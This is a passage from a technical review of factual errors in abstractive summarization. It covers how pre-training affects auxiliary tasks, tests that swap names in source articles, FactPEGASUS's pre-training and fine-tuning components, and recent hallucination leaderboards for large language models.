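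Selecting among randomly sampled candidates from BART, PEGASUS and T5 raised the average score on FIZZ, a factuality measure not used in the selection, from 39.4 to 52.4 on CNN/DailyMail and from 16.9 to 27.8 on XSum. Much of this gain came from undoing damage done by random sampling, which is a poor way to write a summary. On CNN/DailyMail, a form of beam search scored 68.4 without selection, and selecting among beam-search candidates lowered the score to 65.9.

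Crowd workers rated the factuality of BART's beam-search summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale of 1 to 5. The summaries scored 4.87 with selection and 4.79 without it, while the human-written references scored 4.57.

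## What pre-training changes

BART and PEGASUS have less to learn from auxiliary tasks than the summarizers of 2018 did, because both models are already fluent before fine-tuning. But pre-training also stores facts about the world in a model's weights, and those facts can appear in summaries of articles that never mention them.

### Gains with and without pre-training

Gan et al. and Magooda et al. each tested auxiliary tasks on two models, one with more pre-training than the other. The table shows the change in ROUGE-1.

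| Auxiliary task | Less pre-training | More pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting facts for court records | LSTM, +1.5 | PEGASUS, +0.7 |
| Paraphrase detection | BERT with a new decoder, +1.0 | T5, +0.7 |
| Concept detection | BERT with a new decoder, +0.3 | T5, −0.6 |
| Extractive summarization | BERT with a new decoder, +1.7 | T5, −6.1 |

The model with more pre-training gained less from the auxiliary tasks in every row, and in two rows its score fell. But the models in each pair differ in more than pre-training. The court-record LSTM encodes a trial one utterance at a time and can copy words, while PEGASUS reads the trial as one long text. Their loss weights also differ, and the LSTM's figure covers only one of the two court-record tasks. In the other three rows, the model with less pre-training already had a pre-trained encoder, and T5 had already trained on news summaries.

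Neither study ran a clean comparison, which would train one architecture from both random and pre-trained weights, each with and without the auxiliary task. The pattern is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Ye and colleagues' preference training showed a similar pattern on AlignScore, a factuality measure. On XSum, it raised BART's score far more than Llama's. Llama's much higher starting score of 86.1 can't fully explain the difference, because BART started at 84.9 on Reddit posts and still gained 9.2 points.

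### Facts supplied from memory

When BART restores a masked name that occurs nowhere else in the passage, it must rely on associations learned from other text. Pre-training rewards it for getting such names right. Researchers call facts stored this way parametric knowledge. After fine-tuning, the decoder still combines these associations with what cross-attention retrieves from the article, and its output doesn't show which of the two a word came from.

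PEGASUS probably added Ivan Watson to its summary of the Yemen story because the CNN correspondent's name would often appear in the network's stories about foreign conflicts. The model could have learned this association in pre-training or from the CNN articles used in fine-tuning, and it's impossible to tell which from the summary alone.

Xiao and Carenini give another example, from XSum, that is much like "Norfolk" in the bridge example. The article is about a campaign over a statue of a Royal Marine in Portsmouth. PEGASUS wrote that the campaign wanted to keep the statue "in Hampshire", a county the article never names. Portsmouth is in Hampshire, so the detail is true but unfaithful. The version of PEGASUS that could copy names wrote "Portsmouth".

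The facts a model recalls are often wrong, even when its training data contained the right ones. *HALoGEN* traces language models' false statements back to their training text. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the training text often contained the correct information.

### Changing a name in the source

If a summarizer takes a name from the article, then changing the name in the article should change the summary. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, tested this on PEGASUS and BART:

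1. Choose a name that occurs in both the article and its reference summary.
2. Pick a replacement of the same type, such as another place, from the fine-tuning data.
3. Make the replacement throughout the article and the reference.
4. Keep the pair only if the pre-trained model, before fine-tuning, strongly favours the original name.

They then measured how much less readily the fine-tuned model produces the new name than the old one. Let e be the first token of the original name, D the article and s the preceding words of the reference, with primes for the altered versions. The gap is

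$$P(e\mid D,s)-P(e'\mid D',s')$$

If a model gives "Turkey" a probability of 0.8 with the original article and gives its replacement a probability of 0.1 with the altered article, the gap is 0.7. A model that follows both articles equally well has a gap of zero.

| Training | PEGASUS, XSum | BART, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | BART, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.451 | 0.438 |
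| Filtered references | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.390 | 0.374 |
| Contrastive (CLIFF) | 0.727 | 0.742 | 0.452 | 0.435 |
| CLIFF with altered articles | 0.132 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.074 |

CLIFF's contrastive loss made almost no difference, and filtering helped a little. By far the largest improvement came from adding altered articles to the training data, equal in number to 10% of the original set. Their target summaries match the altered text rather than what the model learned in pre-training, so the summary loss itself trains the model to follow the article.

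The large gaps in the first row don't represent ordinary articles, because the fourth step selects names on which the pre-trained model already had a large gap. Song and colleagues also used a less circular selection, choosing names to which pre-trained PEGASUS gave a probability above 0.05 when its "article" was a single full stop. With these names, fine-tuned PEGASUS had smaller but still considerable gaps of 0.55 to 0.63 on XSum.

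The success in the last row should also be discounted somewhat, because the same procedure produced the alterations used for training and testing. Models did best on the kind of replacement they had trained on. For example, a BART model trained on names that seemed very unlikely in context had a gap of 0.08 on other such names, but 0.29 on more plausible ones.

The altered training data made little difference on unaltered XSum articles. Adding it to CLIFF changed the QuestEval score from 33.27 to 33.26 for PEGASUS and from 33.32 to 33.39 for BART. Song and colleagues conclude that following an altered article and being faithful to an ordinary one are largely separate abilities. However, filtering improved both in their experiments, which suggests some connection.

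In one test article, about a Canadian woman arrested for insulting the president, "Turkey" was replaced with "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. After ordinary training and after filtering, BART still wrote that the woman had insulted the president of Turkey, and with CLIFF it wrote that the arrest was in Turkey. The article still contained clues to the original country, President Erdogan and the town of Kars, but connecting Erdogan to Turkey takes outside knowledge. A search method designed to find more faithful wording combined the two places and called Erdogan president of "the Portballintrae province". Only the model trained on altered articles put the arrest in Portballintrae.

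In another article, about a shopping centre, "Cherry Island" replaced "London". BART moved the centre to Londonderry after ordinary training, after filtering and with CLIFF, and the search method placed it in Northern Ireland, probably because the article mentions a Northern Ireland loan book. The model trained on altered articles got the place right but added that the sale was "for an undisclosed sum", which the article doesn't say. Training on altered names doesn't address additions of that kind.

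The problem persisted in a larger model, GPT-3.5. On XSum, altering a name lowered GPT-3.5's QuestEval score by about 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 for ordinary PEGASUS and 1.2 for PEGASUS trained on altered articles. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 lost 0.85 points and ordinary PEGASUS only 0.43, even though Song and colleagues had chosen the names to conflict with what PEGASUS had stored.

The fine-tuning data also affects whether a new loss helps. *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency* (Song, Park and colleagues) compares ordinary, unlikelihood and contrastive training of BART on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The effect on factual consistency depended on both the loss and the dataset, so a loss that helps on CNN/DailyMail, where copying works well, needs a separate test on XSum. The researchers also gave the models mismatched articles to see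 how much their predictions depended on the source. The less consistent models were more likely to have learned to write summaries without regard to the article.

### FactPEGASUS: building factuality into pre-training

A model acquires much of its tendency to generate unsupported details during pre-training, so changing the pre-training task might reduce it. *FACTPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) changes that task and adds three components to fine-tuning. The resulting model, FactPEGASUS, has 175 million parameters and uses the BART-base architecture.

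PEGASUS's pre-training selects sentences by word overlap, so a chosen sentence may still contain something the rest of the document doesn't support. In Wan and Bansal's example, a document is about a fire in Seattle, but the sentence with the most overlap is about a fire in Denver. They therefore add a FactCC verdict to the score of each sentence xᵢ in a document D:

$$s_i=\mathrm{ROUGE}(x_i,D\setminus x_i)+\mathrm{FactCC}(x_i,D\setminus x_i)$$

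FactCC checks each sentence xᵢ against D∖xᵢ, the rest of the document, and gives 1 if the rest supports the sentence and 0 otherwise, so the method selects a supported sentence over the Denver one. The model learns to write only the top-scoring sentence, because each extra sentence it trains on could be unsupported. Running FactCC on all the pre-training data would be too slow, so the method applies it only to the five sentences with the highest ROUGE scores in each document.

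The three fine-tuning components are:

- The *corrector* edits reference summaries. If the article has only part of a name, it shortens the name to match, so "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta". It deletes other unsupported names, dates and numbers, along with words that depend on them.
- The *contrastor* is an auxiliary loss that pulls the summary's vector towards the article's vector and pushes away summaries with swapped names.
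- The *connector* puts the mask symbol from pre-training at the start of each article, so that summarizing looks like the task the model already learned.

The corrector lets the model train on every pair, while filtering discards many of them. It would turn "Westmere Bridge in Norfolk has closed" into "Westmere Bridge has closed". Deleting names and numbers altered about 153,000 of the 204,000 XSum training references. The deletion rule can also damage references. It removed the subject of a sentence about the cyclist Becky James, leaving "Won her second Olympic silver", and in a guide to dealing with a stalker, it turned "Call 911 if you think you are in danger" into "Call if you think you are in danger".

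The contrastor's loss has the same form as CLIFF's, but it compares summaries with the article instead of with each other, which is closer to what faithfulness means. It compares the average of the encoder's vectors for the article with the average of the decoder's vectors for each summary. Its τ is 0.05 instead of 1, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If the reference has a similarity of 0.8 to the article and each of five altered summaries has 0.7, the loss is 0.52. With a τ of 1, it would be 1.71, close to the 1.79 it would be if all six summaries were equally similar to the article. Wan and Bansal give this loss a weight λ of 5.

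The table shows what each part contributed on XSum. Sentence error is the percentage of summary sentences with an unsupported grammatical link between words, so lower is better. "PEGASUS" here is a same-size version that Wan and Bansal trained themselves.

| Version | ROUGE-L | Sentence error | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 33.17 | 60.01 | 24.14 |
| Factual pre-training only | 32.99 | 59.30 | 24.94 |
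| With contrastor | 32.14 | 57.61 | 25.26 |
| With corrector | 31.19 | 38.96 | 33.79 |
| With contrastor and corrector | 31.17 | 38.92 | 34.17 |
| Full FactPEGASUS | 31.17 | 38.66 | 34.32 |
| PEGASUS with all three components | 31.49 | 39.37 | 32.43 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the corrector, which cleans the data and isn't an auxiliary task. The contrastor lowers sentence error by 1.7 points when used alone, but hardly at all once the references are clean. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be noise. The contrastor and corrector help ordinary PEGASUS about as much as the model with factual pre-training.

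Factual pre-training had a clear effect before fine-tuning. With the connector but no XSum training, the model scored 35.1 on FactCC, compared with 24.5 for ordinary PEGASUS, and its sentence error was 38.9, compared with 43.6. The FactCC gain is partly circular, because FactCC was also used to choose the pre-training sentences. Ordinary fine-tuning on XSum's references reduced the advantage to 0.8 points on FactCC and 0.7 on sentence error, and the model made far more errors than it had before fine-tuning.

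Sentence error rose with as few as ten training examples. Adding the corrector and contrastor made it fall, reaching 33.0 after 1,000 examples, but the model trained on the full dataset had a sentence error of 38.7 and a higher ROUGE-L. The corrector checks only names, dates and numbers, so the references still contain other unsupported claims, which may explain the later rise.

Crowd workers judged 39.7% of FactPEGASUS's summaries of 100 XSum articles factual, against 27.3% for PEGASUS and 29.3% for BART trained with CLIFF. Both differences were statistically significant. Informativeness hardly changed, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from saying less. The gains were smaller on other data. On Gigaword headlines, FactPEGASUS had a sentence error of 19.3, compared with 19.7 for the smaller BART.

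FactPEGASUS also still tended, to some extent, to produce stored names. Song and colleagues measured a gap of 0.60 on their altered-name test, with names selected less strictly than for PEGASUS. Adding altered articles to the fine-tuning data reduced the gap to 0.15.

### How often current language models add unsupported content

Better summarizers can make errors that are harder to detect, which complicates claims about progress. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), Tang, Goyal and colleagues combined nine collections of human-checked summaries and grouped the summaries by the age of the summarizer. On CNN/DailyMail, the question-answering detector QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% on summaries from pre-Transformer models but only 61.6% on those from BART, PEGASUS and T5, where guessing gives 50%. On XSum, several detectors did slightly better on the newer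 summaries. In every generation of models, about 70% of XSum errors were extrinsic (invented details), so pre-training didn't reduce their share.

The largest recent test comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. In late 2025 it had language models summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It instructed the models to use only the passage, not their own knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that Vectara's detector flagged, excluding articles the model declined to summarize.

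Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The models made more errors on longer and more technical articles. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures describe late 2025.

These error rates are well below BART's on XSum, where Cao and Wang's annotators found an extrinsic error in 58.7% of summaries. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because BART was trained on XSum's flawed references, while these models were told to keep to the source.

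A second ranking uses a different judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a language model that receives examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges a new summary. Results in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) include:

| Model | Summaries with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
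| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% |

Vectara's results might suggest that models trained to reason at length are worse summarizers. FaithJudge's results support this less, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o.

When error rates are this low, the judge's mistakes can greatly distort them. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an error, and the judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. The measured error rate will be 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged summaries will be faithful. *HALoGEN*'s automatic checker agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 facts from summaries. A difference of one or two points between models on such a ranking is weak evidence that one is more faithful.

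### Auxiliary tasks on decoder-only models

BART and PEGASUS now serve mainly as research models and as small summarizers for particular fields. Ye et al. and Soetedjo et al. both used BART in 2026, and other recent work adapts BART or its French relative BARThez to medical notes and French documents. One attraction is short training time, as Wan and Bansal fine-tuned their model on XSum in eight hours.

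Most current language models are decoder-only, so they use the same weights to process the article and generate the summary, as one continuous text. Unlike a name classifier on BART's encoder, a classifier on the article's tokens in a decoder-only model would train weights that also generate the summary. It could therefore make the model rely more or less on the source.

Labeling names would also be harder in a standard decoder-only model, where each token's vector depends only on the text before it. The vector for "Westmere Bridge" in the opening sentence can't reflect anything later in the article. A classifier would work better if it made its predictions after the last sentence, when the whole article is available.

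Nobody seems to have published a test of name or fact classifiers on a large decoder-only summarizer. In the closest experiment, Phi-3.5-mini learned to write plans of a story's events as a separate training task. A check of five stories found no gain in faithfulness, but that sample is too small to rule one out.

Work on these models has focused on rewards and preferences for whole summaries, with mixed results. For example, Jeong and colleagues rewarded text that the source makes more likely, which reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's false claims about conversations but not about scientific papers.
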